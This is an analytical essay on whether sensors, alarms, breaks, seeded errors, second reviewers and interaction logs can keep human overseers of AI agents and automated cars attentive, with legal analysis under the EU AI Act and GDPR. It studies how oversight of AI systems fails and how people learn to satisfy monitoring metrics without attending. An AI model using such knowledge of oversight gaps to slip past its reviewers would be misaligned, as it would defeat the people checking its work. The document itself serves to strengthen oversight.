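Many bodily signals drift over a session, and a model can exploit the drift. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the causes: settling nerves, growing drowsiness, dry eyes, hunger, caffeine cravings and slipping sensors. Each combination of these is nearly unique to a few minutes of recording. If a researcher cuts the recording into short windows and randomly assigns them to training and test sets, almost every test window has close neighbours in the training set. The model can then identify which few minutes a window came from and repeat the label it learned for them.

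White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, measured the effect. They took existing brain-wave recordings of 15 people watching film clips about three minutes long and cut the recording for each clip into one-second windows. Then they swapped the emotion labels of half the clips at random, which destroyed any real link between label and emotion. When they split the windows at random between training and test data, one model still scored 92.1%, slightly more than its 90.9% with the true labels. When they kept all the windows from a clip on the same side of the split, accuracy on the swapped labels fell to about chance.

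Keeping blocks together can also bias the accuracy estimate. White and Power found that random splitting overstated accuracy by up to 25%, while splitting by block understated it by up to 11%. They recommend reporting both. In three workload data sets covering 74 people, Schroeder and colleagues found that the choice of splitting method alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 30.4%. They cite a review in which 93% of studies named their testing method but only 25% explained how they had divided the data. Both papers concern brain waves, but HRV and pupil size also drift.

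In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) used wristbands to record pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement in four men as they supervised a partly automated Toyota on public highways. Models trained on a driver's own data sorted his state into four levels of awareness with 92.68% accuracy, compared with 54% for models trained on the other three drivers. The researchers conclude that bodily signs of awareness are highly individual and that monitoring systems should adapt to each driver.

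They may be right, but the comparison can't show it. Each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every three seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of data. The researchers assigned 70% of the windows to training at random, so about 91% of test windows had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The personalised models were therefore tested mostly on data that overlapped heavily with their training data, an advantage the models for unseen drivers didn't have. Each driver took part in a single intensive session, so nobody knows how well a personalised model would work on the same man a week later.

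The 54% score is better than the roughly one third that always guessing a driver's most common level would have achieved. But it may not reflect awareness, because the experimenters varied whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, and a wristband that records movement could detect that.

Choosing the measures can leak information as well. Prendez selected the best predictors using all the sessions and then tested the models by leaving out one observation at a time, so the left-out data had already influenced the choice. The selected eye measures were also completely different with 15 participants than with 23, and an unstable list of predictors is a sign of trouble. With 15, they were the number of saccades and how much that number varied. With 23, they were pupil size, the number of fixations, and the average lengths of fixations and saccades.

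Two checks catch most of these problems. The first, from White and Power, is to randomly swap the labels of whole blocks and retrain the model. Any accuracy above chance then comes from time or some other feature of the blocks. The second is to train another model using only the time of day, the minutes since the watch began and the length of each request. If it predicts as well as the model that uses the sensors, the sensors are unnecessary.

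### Setting the threshold

A model usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Results from test sets with about as many failures as successes make this decision look much easier than it is.

In a hypothetical watch divided into 1,000 time windows, 50 windows contain a lapse. The detector catches 80% of lapses (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the other windows (its specificity). It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms are wrong. If the watch lasts three hours, an alarm sounds every 80 seconds on average. The detector's overall accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% a detector would score by never sounding an alarm.

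The same arithmetic applies to the published models. In the test set used by Ghahremani and colleagues, when one model predicted "unanswered", it was right 80% of the time. In the full 18 months of data, correct answers outnumbered unanswered problems by about 14 to one. At that ratio, only about 30% of the model's alarms would be right. The brain-recording method would do worse in real oversight. If an overseer missed one item in 100, and the method was 65% accurate for both misses and correct decisions, 1,000 items would produce about 350 false alarms and six or seven correct ones.

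A builder should choose the alarm threshold using data that has the true proportion of failures and is separate from the final test data. A buyer can ask for two numbers instead of an accuracy figure: how many alarms to expect per shift, and what share of them come before an error the overseer would otherwise have missed.

### Testing on unseen people and later days

The final test should replicate the first day of use. The builder fixes the model and the threshold, then tests them on people whose data was not used in training. If the system needs a personal baseline, these people can provide one, but it should be recorded on an earlier day than the test.

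| | What the model recognised | People | Accuracy (guessing) | On unseen people | On a later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghahremani and colleagues | problems left unanswered | 1 | 87% (about 59%) | not tested | not reported |
| McGuire and Moshfeghi, eye tracking in flight | errors, around the moment they happened | 4 | 82.5% (50%) | 81.6% | not reported |
| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues | four levels of awareness | 4 | 93% (about 33%) | 54% | not tested |
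| Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues | collisions about to be missed | 21 | 65% (50%) | only the threshold came from other people | not tested |

The last column is the most disappointing, particularly for Ghahremani and colleagues. They had 300 sessions over 18 months, so they could have trained on the first year and tested on the rest, which would have shown whether one person's eye signals stay stable. They report only an 80:10:10 split of the data. McGuire and Moshfeghi's model lost one point on unseen pilots, which is encouraging for gaze, but with only four pilots it is hard to know how far to trust that result.

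A model that passes this test can predict misses. To find out whether its alarm also prevents them, a builder has to turn the alarm on in randomly chosen monitoring sessions and compare how many seeded errors the overseers miss with and without it.

### How many misses a perfect warning could prevent

We can estimate how much the best possible warning would help before doing any of this work. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 windows in the invented watch contain an AI error, and that errors and lapses occur independently. Since lapses fill 5% of the watch, an average of half an error falls in a lapse. A perfect warning would detect every lapse and immediately restore the overseer to full alertness. Its benefit would depend almost entirely on how often an alert overseer misses errors.

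| | Errors hard to spot | Errors easy to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate when alert | 60% | 5% |
| Miss rate during a lapse | 90% | 90% |
| Expected misses among ten errors | 6.15 | 0.93 |
| Misses that a perfect warning prevents | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Share of misses prevented | about 2% | about 46% |

When errors are hard to spot, nearly all the misses happen while the overseer is paying attention, so an attention sensor can't help with them. The 60% figure is plausible because it is close to the miss rate for silent defects among the programmers with the faulty coding agent. When errors are easy to spot, as with a command that plainly deletes the wrong folder, almost half the misses come from lapses in attention, and a warning could be worth having.

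The imperfect detector from the same example catches 80% of lapses. When errors are easy to spot, it would prevent about 37% of misses and raise roughly 400 alarms for each miss prevented. When errors are hard to spot, it would raise more than 1,100 alarms for each miss prevented. These figures assume that false alarms do no harm.

These results depend on how common lapses are and when they happen. If the overseer lapsed for 20% of the watch, a perfect warning would prevent about 9% of misses for hard errors and 77% for easy ones. A warning would be more valuable if errors coincided with lapses more often than by chance, which may happen if both tend to occur in long, tedious requests.

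A team should therefore find out why its overseers miss errors before it buys any sensors, which takes much less data than training a model. Forty seeded errors, or about seven watches at six per watch, are enough to tell a miss rate near 60% from one near 10%. Asking overseers where their attention was straight after each decision gives a rough idea of how many misses happened during lapses, whereas asking beforehand would restore their attention. If overseers who say they were concentrating miss most of the seeded errors, the team doesn't need the sensors, because the problem is in how overseers inspect the work and a better alarm won't fix it.

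## What to do when a warning sounds, and what works without sensors

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down. A camera filmed her throughout the trip, so we can estimate what difference a gaze alarm could have made.

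### What an alarm could have changed in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed the video. While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it, leaving her only enough time to start turning the wheel.

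The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and recognised the emergency only in the last 1.2 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. To stop in time, the driver had to be braking fully by about two seconds before impact. So the value of an alarm during that last glance would have depended on how quickly it sounded.

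| Alarm sounds after the driver has looked away for | Time before impact | Time left to look up, see the pedestrian and brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | about 1 second |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | none |

An earlier alarm would have had a better chance of working. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A chime then might have persuaded her to put the phone away, and a live report would have given a supervisor plenty of time to call. We can't know whether either would have worked, because she was already breaking a rule that could get her fired.

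A heart monitor would probably not have helped in the Uber crash. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The driver was about two and a half hours into her shift, had driven for only 45 minutes of it, and could have slept for seven hours the night before. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor.

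Monitoring the road would have done more good than monitoring the driver. The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched them off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. With its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 without any action by the driver, and would have hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test with a dummy also found the car could avoid the collision or slow down a lot.

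### How drivers respond to alerts

Uber had the camera before the crash, but managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who checks the video. The company calls it a coaching tool. We can't tell from Uber's record whether the chime prevents crashes, because the company made several other changes at the same time. It put a second person in each car, left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, and kept its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h.

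Drivers may also learn to avoid setting off an alarm without paying attention to the road. Of the Tempe driver's last 23 glances at the console, 16 lasted less than three seconds, so a three-second alarm would not have sounded for them. Someone following a television show could look up every two seconds and never set it off. A system that adds up the time spent looking away over the past minute would be harder to evade. The same problem could arise in an approval queue, where an overseer who knows the rule could look at each command for the required time while thinking about something else.

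Other companies try to prevent the problem through fatigue management. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists a fatigue programme for test drivers among the company's safety practices. Such programmes are sensible for long shifts, but having one isn't evidence that it prevents errors, and it would have done little to stop a rested driver from being distracted by a phone.

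### Scantracker

Uber's chime responds only when a driver looks away. Scantracker, a tool for security staff who watch walls of camera feeds, also tries to judge how well they are watching. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, describe its three notices:

- **Neglect:** yellow brackets flash around a camera feed that the operator has been ignoring. If the feed is out of view, its name appears at the edge of the operator's vision.
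- **Tunnelling:** an orange bar grows around a feed that the operator has been watching too closely. It disappears after three seconds or when the operator looks away.
- **Vigilance:** a small picture of a clipboard and a cup of coffee appears when the speed of the eyes and the pattern of fixations suggest that vigilance has dropped. It invites the operator to close their eyes for ten seconds.

In 2018, Tremblay and colleagues tested an early version in a simulation with eight camera feeds, only six of which could be on screen at once. Participants watched for incidents such as fires and fights. According to Marois and colleagues, people who received the notices spent less time on visual search than a control group but detected no more incidents. Later experiments with wearable versions also found that scanning improved. A vendor who reports better scanning therefore hasn't yet shown that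 the product helps people detect more incidents.

Marois and colleagues then took Scantracker to the operations centre of Quebec City's airport. Ten operators took part in 25 sessions of about an hour, but only four used the tool, in 13 of the sessions. Those four wore a headset that displayed the notices over a wall of 60 camera feeds. The tool recorded their normal gaze for the first ten minutes. If they were looking at their desk monitors, it waited an extra 20 seconds before giving a vigilance notice, since someone reading an email also moves their eyes slowly.

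| Notice | Usefulness at the airport, out of 10 | Usefulness in an earlier laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 4.00 | 7.0 |
| Vigilance | 3.57 | 5.0 |
| Tunnelling | 2.33 | 5.5 |

Marois and colleagues describe the airport ratings as near the middle of the scale. That description is generous because all three averages were below the midpoint of 5.5, although with only four raters, the analysis couldn't reliably distinguish them from it. The researchers suggest that experienced operators need less help with routine work.

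The operators' comments suggest a more specific problem: watching cameras was only part of their job. One said the notices were a useful reminder to look up from other tasks. Another found it harder to concentrate on paperwork because of the constant wait for the next notice. A third found it disruptive to receive notices about some cameras while looking at others. Operators who used the tool also rated their own performance lower than the control group did (6.2 out of 10 versus 9.4). Marois and colleagues think the tool may have made operators more aware of what they were neglecting. It may also have got in their way, and the two groups were different people, so the reason for the lower ratings is unclear.

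The study didn't measure detection, because security rules prevented the researchers from interfering with the work and real incidents were too rare to wait for. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that a surveillance operator in a local police station meets one critical incident every four days, and the 13 sessions with Scantracker lasted less than 14 hours in total. The researchers conclude that the tool can offer useful assistance, but four people's opinions are weak support for that, especially when the only detection result the researchers cite, from 2018, showed no benefit.

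### Gaze-based support that improved performance

Other tools have improved results, all in simulations. Taylor and colleagues built EyeFrame in 2015 for people controlling four to ten search-and-rescue agents, each shown on its own map. It put a red frame around the maps the person had neglected most. Marois and colleagues report that its users rescued more targets than people in two control conditions, particularly with more than six agents, and reacted faster.

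*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a similar idea on 25 students, most with military training. Each protected a convoy with the help of three drones. If a student didn't look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. Each student did one trial with these cues and one without. Their scores combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late air strikes.

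Scores were higher with the cues, but only among students who had done the trial without them first. This looks like a practice effect, though the cues may also have helped. If practice and the cues each raised scores by the same amount, students who got the cues second would benefit from both, while students who got them first would lose the cues as they gained practice, so their scores would stay level. The results roughly fit this pattern. Jei and colleagues also suggest that the cues may mainly help people who already know the task, and the data can't rule that out.

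It is less clear why the cues helped. Afterwards, 88% of the students said they hadn't noticed them, and the cues didn't significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. The experiment also had no trial in which the cues appeared regardless of gaze, so it can't show whether the eye tracker added anything to an ordinary on-screen alert.

The results of Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, are similarly ambiguous. Thirty volunteers ran six simulated drones and had to judge 170 photographs for targets before each drone left its area. With an adaptive control station they were 8% faster, and the number of tasks they failed to complete fell from about eight to between four and five. But only one of the station's four extra features used gaze, to recommend which drone to deal with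 next. The volunteers found two simpler features more helpful: a panel that changed colour as time ran out, and a countdown.

In all three experiments, people had several things to watch, and the system directed them to one. None of the systems used heart-rate variability or a general estimate of vigilance. For an approval queue, the closest equivalent would be to highlight the path in a delete command when the overseer tries to approve the command without having looked at the path. That would help overseers catch errors they haven't looked at, but not errors they read and misunderstand.

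### Choosing a response

When lapses are rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is fairly accurate, so the response to an alarm has to be tolerable when nothing is wrong. The table gives my judgment of the main options.

| Response | Cost each time | Harm when the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the overseer | a moment of attention | small, but people learn to ignore alerts |
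| Give the overseer a break | minutes of lost work, or someone to cover | the overseer loses the thread of the work |
| Hand over to someone else | a qualified replacement and a briefing | a person who understands the situation gives way to one who doesn't yet |
| Send the item to a second reviewer | another person's time on one decision | a short delay |
| Slow or pause the AI | idle time for the agent | a short delay in a queue, but possible danger in traffic |

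Each alert takes little effort to handle, but the effort adds up. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. It also cites studies of hospitals in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid. Staff in both settings learn to ignore the warnings.

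Taking a break at every alarm would use too much of the overseer's time. The hypothetical detector described earlier would sound 135 times in a three-hour watch. If the overseer closed their eyes for ten seconds each time, as Scantracker suggests, they would see nothing for more than 22 minutes of the watch.

The harm from slowing the AI depends on the job. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, so the software waited one second before responding to an emergency. In Tempe, that second used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the crash. An approval queue doesn't have this conflict, because an agent that waits 30 seconds for permission to delete a folder harms nobody.

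When the overseer is reviewing a queue, I would start by holding the item and highlighting what they haven't read. If the action is hard to undo, a second person should see the item too. A break makes sense only when several alarms come close together, or when the overseer has also missed a known error. In a car there is no time to brief a replacement, so the alert has to come within about two seconds and the car must be able to slow down safely on its own.

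### Breaks and rotation

Scheduled breaks have better evidence behind them than any sensor-based alarm, though the benefit depends on the work. In Mackworth's clock test, half an hour's rest fully restored performance. But among the airport baggage screeners, longer sessions reduced detection only when images came quickly, so breaks are most likely to help overseers who can't control their own pace.

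The usual time between breaks may also be too long for monotonous work. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber required a break after four and a half hours of driving and recommended one after two and a half. It later required one after two hours and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. But *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies to support its expectation that signs of fatigue from monotony can appear within 15 minutes when a car drives itself and the person has nothing else to do. If so, a change of task every half hour would be more useful than a long rest after two hours.

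Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shifts for people who oversee AI agents. They also suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and doing it without, so that they keep the skills they need to judge its work. This proposal is reasoned but untested. Rotation also requires each new overseer to work out what the agent has done so far and why, a drawback that laboratory tasks don't capture.

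Sensor readings could improve on a fixed break schedule if they were used to give earlier breaks to overseers whose attention is slipping and later ones to those who are still alert. To test this, a team could give two groups the same total break time, schedule one group's breaks from sensor readings and the other's at fixed times, and compare how many seeded errors each group misses.

### Seeded errors

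Seeded errors measure whether the overseer catches mistakes, which is what the employer cares about. Airports already use them in baggage screening. Seeded errors may also improve detection by making targets more common and giving people immediate feedback. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error should lead to a break, a rotation or retraining.

However, a single miss is a poor reason to send someone on a break. An overseer who reliably catches 80% of seeded errors and sees six in a watch will miss at least one in about 74% of watches. Results pooled over several weeks can show who needs training or which kinds of error people overlook, but a single afternoon has too few seeded errors to show that someone's attention failed. Overseers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors.

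Gaze tracking could add the most by helping explain why an overseer misses seeded errors, since it can show whether they looked at the relevant words. If they usually looked, the remedy is better training or a clearer display. Otherwise, highlighting the unread part before approval might prevent the next miss.

### A second reviewer

Until autumn 2017, Uber's cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this made the driver's job harder and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have seen the pedestrian and would have reminded the driver of her duties. The driver was streaming a television show, which she probably would not have done next to a colleague.

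Breast screening provides better evidence. Early in a batch in the Norwegian data, each reader caught about 89% of the cancers that at least one of the pair found, so a single reader would have missed about one in nine of them.

A second reviewer helps less when everyone tends to miss the same errors. Among the programmers with the faulty coding agent, three of 12 missed the defect in the refunds task, and 11 of 12 missed the one in the class times task. Two such programmers working independently would both miss the refunds defect about 6% of the time and the class times defect about 84% of the time. A better set of tests, or a second reviewer with different knowledge, would help more with the class times defect than another similar programmer.

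The second reviewer can be software. Anthropic's automated classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A human reviewer is still useful where the right answer depends on information the software doesn't have, such as who else uses a folder. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit when the AI's work is approved, which would rule out most people who now approve their own coding agent's actions.

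Having two people review every decision doubles the staff time. An eye tracker could reduce that time by flagging for a second review only the decisions where the first reviewer didn't read the important part. A rule that sends only irreversible actions to a second person could also reduce it. The rule is cheaper and also covers errors that the first reviewer read but misunderstood.

### Interaction logs

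Approval software can record how long each request was on screen, whether the overseer opened the details, and what they decided. Mitchell and colleagues propose several warning signs:

- Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same.
- Review times don't rise as the agent's actions become more complex.
- The overseer objects less often as time passes.
- The overseer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

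Some evidence supports using time as a warning sign. In the experiment with the coding agent, time on task and pauses in typing distinguished catches from misses better than heart data did, although part of that difference came from repairing the defects. The evidence for using a drop in objections is weaker, because the rise in approvals on GitHub could mean either careless reviewers or better code. Seeded errors would help distinguish these explanations, because an overseer who objects less often but still catches the planted mistakes has probably learned to trust good work.

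Mitchell and colleagues warn that such logs are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to satisfy the measure. If software flags every approval made in under five seconds, some overseers will wait six seconds and then click. An eye tracker could distinguish reading from waiting, at least until people learned to move their eyes over the text without reading it. I would first use the logs to find requests that overseers approve faster than anyone could read them, and add gaze tracking only if overseers also missed many errors in requests they had spent long enough on to read.

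### Estimating capacity from the workplace

Conklin and colleagues propose using an overseer's surroundings, instead of their body, to estimate how much they can handle. Their example is a submarine technician who helps run the combat system and, in their proposal, also watches a security display for a network of almost a thousand devices. An AI system investigates suspicious events on the network and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. Eye trackers and electrodes would be impractical there, but the submarine already records what is happening around the technician.

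The proposal turns those records into simple rules. Load is high if a weapon is powered, or if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It is low if the submarine is deep or the crew is training. A separate score rises when communication links are open, because an attack is then more likely.

The system combines these scores with the estimated risk of each event. It can handle the event and keep a record, ask the technician to check the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or send the event to experts on shore if the submarine can reach them. When load is high, it sends the technician fewer low-value events. When an attack is more likely, it asks for human input more readily. To guard against complacency, it occasionally sends the technician events it would otherwise have handled alone. It keeps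 every hidden event for later audit.

Conklin and colleagues call the central claim a hypothesis and haven't yet tested whether these conditions predict worse reviews. The rules also deal mainly with overload. A quiet passage in deep water counts as low load, so the system treats the technician as having spare capacity, but according to underload theories, attention tends to drift during long quiet periods. Sending more events for review at such times might keep the technician engaged, or it might lead to a series of careless approvals.

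Anyone who could raise the estimated load could also reduce what the technician sees, which is a security problem. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals that an attacker might influence, but they list alert volume as an input to their capacity estimate.

An office could test the idea more easily than a submarine. The software that runs an approval queue already records how many agents are waiting, how long each request is and how long the overseer has been working. A team could check whether people miss more seeded errors when the queue is long, and limit the number of agents per person if they do. These records give the same estimate for any two people with the same queue, even if one is reading carefully and the other is daydreaming. A body sensor would be worth adding only if it could predict which of the two will miss the next error.

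## Consent, data protection and the law on monitoring staff

An employer might not be allowed to use a sensor even if it could predict which of two overseers will miss the next error. In the EU, before recording anything, the employer has to work out what the system infers about the person, whether anyone's life or health depends on the work, which legal ground covers the data, and who will see the readings. A record of which words an overseer looked at raises fewer legal problems than a score for how bored they seem, even if the same camera produces both.

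### What Article 14 asks for

The duty in Article 14 of the AI Act falls mainly on the provider, the company that supplies the AI, though an employer might cite it as a reason to install such a sensor. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

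None of this obliges anyone to measure attention. Awareness is also a weak requirement, because an overseer who knows about automation bias can still approve the wrong command. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven split of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". A gaze alarm could count as support, but so could breaks or a second reviewer.

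Many jobs overseeing AI fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Software that marks possible cancers on mammograms would normally qualify, but a general coding agent normally would not. For cars, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law.

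The high-risk duties have not started either. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

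### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The amendment left this ban unchanged. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. This gives employers little reassurance, because the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of their enforcement.

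The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed interpretation of the ban, though they are not binding on courts. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly and counts eye tracking and heartbeats as biometric data, so the ban can cover both. But the Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue and suggests a break is not emotion recognition.

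Employers may not monitor general stress levels, even for health and safety, or use AI to detect burnout. They also may not measure boredom or anxiety unless stress or a "lack of concentration" would pose a specific danger, as it might for someone working with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, they may not use the data to assess performance.

The safety exception protects only life and health, not property. It could cover the safety operator in a robotaxi, but probably not an overseer whose mistake would delete a customer's folder. The employer must also show that the monitoring is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would serve the same purpose. That would be hard for heart-rate variability, since the employer can measure missed errors directly by seeding errors into the work, and nobody has shown that heart-rate variability predicts when an overseer will miss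 one.

### Whether an "attention falling" score is legal

Attention is not clearly an emotion or a physical state, and the European Commission's examples do not settle whether the ban covers measuring it. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, because this infers no emotion, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. The second example is partly circular, since it assumes that the system recognises emotions. However, the Commission also makes an exception for dangerous lapses of concentration, which suggests it thinks the ban can cover measuring concentration.

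The table applies this reasoning to what a warning system might report about an overseer. A court could disagree.

| What the system reports | Is it banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer hasn't looked at the path in this command | probably not | it records where the eyes went, as in the exam |
| The overseer's eyelids are closing | probably not | drowsiness is close to the fatigue that the Act excludes |
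| Attention is falling, based on pupils and HRV | unclear | the score may amount to a measure of boredom or interest |
| The overseer is bored or stressed | yes, unless life or health is at risk | the Commission names both states |

A vendor can't escape the ban by renaming a boredom score a "fatigue index". The Commission rejects the similar move of calling an emotion an attitude. A rise in HRV can accompany either drowsiness or boredom, which makes the vendor's position harder to defend. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its *Red Lines under EU AI Act* post on emotion recognition, also warns that the line between emotions and fatigue is thin and that drawing it would take case-by-case analysis. An employer would take less legal risk with separate reports of closing eyelids and unread text than with a general attention score. Those are also the two uses of eye tracking with the clearest scientific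 support.

A system that is not covered by the ban may still be high-risk. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of Commission guidance, systems that detect purely physical states fall outside the high-risk category for biometrics. But heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that, under a draft of the guidance, smartwatch systems that detect feelings fall within that category.

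But the Act has a separate high-risk category for employment, which includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, or assigns tasks based on individual behaviour. A monitor that decides who should hand over a queue could easily fit that description. From December 2027, the employer would then have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the monitor, and appoint someone to oversee it.

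### Health data and the weakness of consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act and defines biometric data more narrowly. Under the GDPR, bodily data are biometric only if they can be used to identify someone, and the strictest rules apply when an organisation uses them for that purpose. An eye tracker that only checks whether an overseer has read a line therefore probably avoids those rules, although the AI Act treats its data as biometric. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under the AI Act's preamble, the two definitions should be read together. If courts applied the GDPR's definition to the AI Act, many emotion-recognition systems would fall outside the Act's workplace ban.

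Heart data are more sensitive because the intervals between beats can reveal an irregular rhythm. An employer should assume they are health data, which the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing unless an exception applies. Possible exceptions include explicit consent, duties under employment law and occupational medicine. The last two depend partly on national law, so a design that is lawful in one EU country may be unlawful in another.

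Consent to monitoring must be freely given, and few employees can comfortably refuse a manager's request. In 2017, the EU's national data protection authorities jointly advised that employees are highly unlikely to be able to validly consent to an employer tracking their health data through wearables. They thought this was true even if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only group totals. The European Commission nevertheless writes in a footnote to its guidelines that emotion-recognition systems at work will also need consent under data protection law, but it doesn't explain how an employee could give it freely.

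Consent is also an unstable basis for a safety system, because an overseer can withdraw it at any time. If people lose shifts for withdrawing, their colleagues' consent isn't free.

For gaze data that aren't health data, an employer would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the overseer's rights. That test can be strict. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered it to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, but still required the bank to weigh the employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position. An employer planning to track gaze should expect to weigh overseers' interests separately too, and to carry out a data protection impact assessment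 before the first recording.

### Car warnings and an Illinois law

EU vehicle law is a possible model for an approval queue. Since July 2024, all new cars have needed a system that warns drowsy drivers, and since July 2026 they have also needed one that warns distracted drivers. Both systems must work as a closed loop. They may not continuously record or keep more data than the warning needs, they must delete the data immediately after processing, and third parties may never have access to it.

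An overseer's eye tracker could work the same way, highlighting an unread file path in a delete command and then discarding the gaze points. Unlike Uber's chime, which also alerts a supervisor, it would not send a report to a manager.

However, deleting gaze data immediately makes it harder to find out whether a warning works, because developers need records that link gaze to missed errors. A personal baseline also has to last from one day to the next. One solution is to test the system for a limited period on paid volunteers who don't work for the employer, then run it without storing gaze data. The baseline could be a few summary figures kept on the overseer's own device.

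The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 relies much more on consent. A private company must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The law covers scans of the iris, retina and face geometry but not heartbeats, so it would not apply to a chest strap. It might apply to a camera that maps the face to find the eyelids, and truck drivers have sued over cameras that monitor them in the cab.

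The law also allows employers to make signing the release a condition of employment, and in the EU that kind of pressure weakens consent. A system could therefore be lawful to use on overseers in Chicago but not on those doing the same job in Berlin.

### The case for monitoring

The best argument for monitoring staff is the safety of other people, such as a pedestrian who can't choose whether the safety operator in an approaching robotaxi is watching the road. A gaze alarm is a modest intrusion when a lapse could kill someone within seconds.

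Monitoring could also help the overseer. An alarm might justify a break that a manager would otherwise refuse, and a record of repeated alarms could show that a shift was too long. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure because they were nearest to it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Monitoring records can help or incriminate an overseer in that position, so it matters who controls them.

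### From support to appraisal

Longo works in a Dutch research project that is developing drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. The project is exploring whether a swarm should take over more decisions when bodily signals suggest its operator is overloaded. Longo warns of function creep, in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. An employer could, for example, use fatigue readings in productivity rankings, promotion decisions or disciplinary cases.

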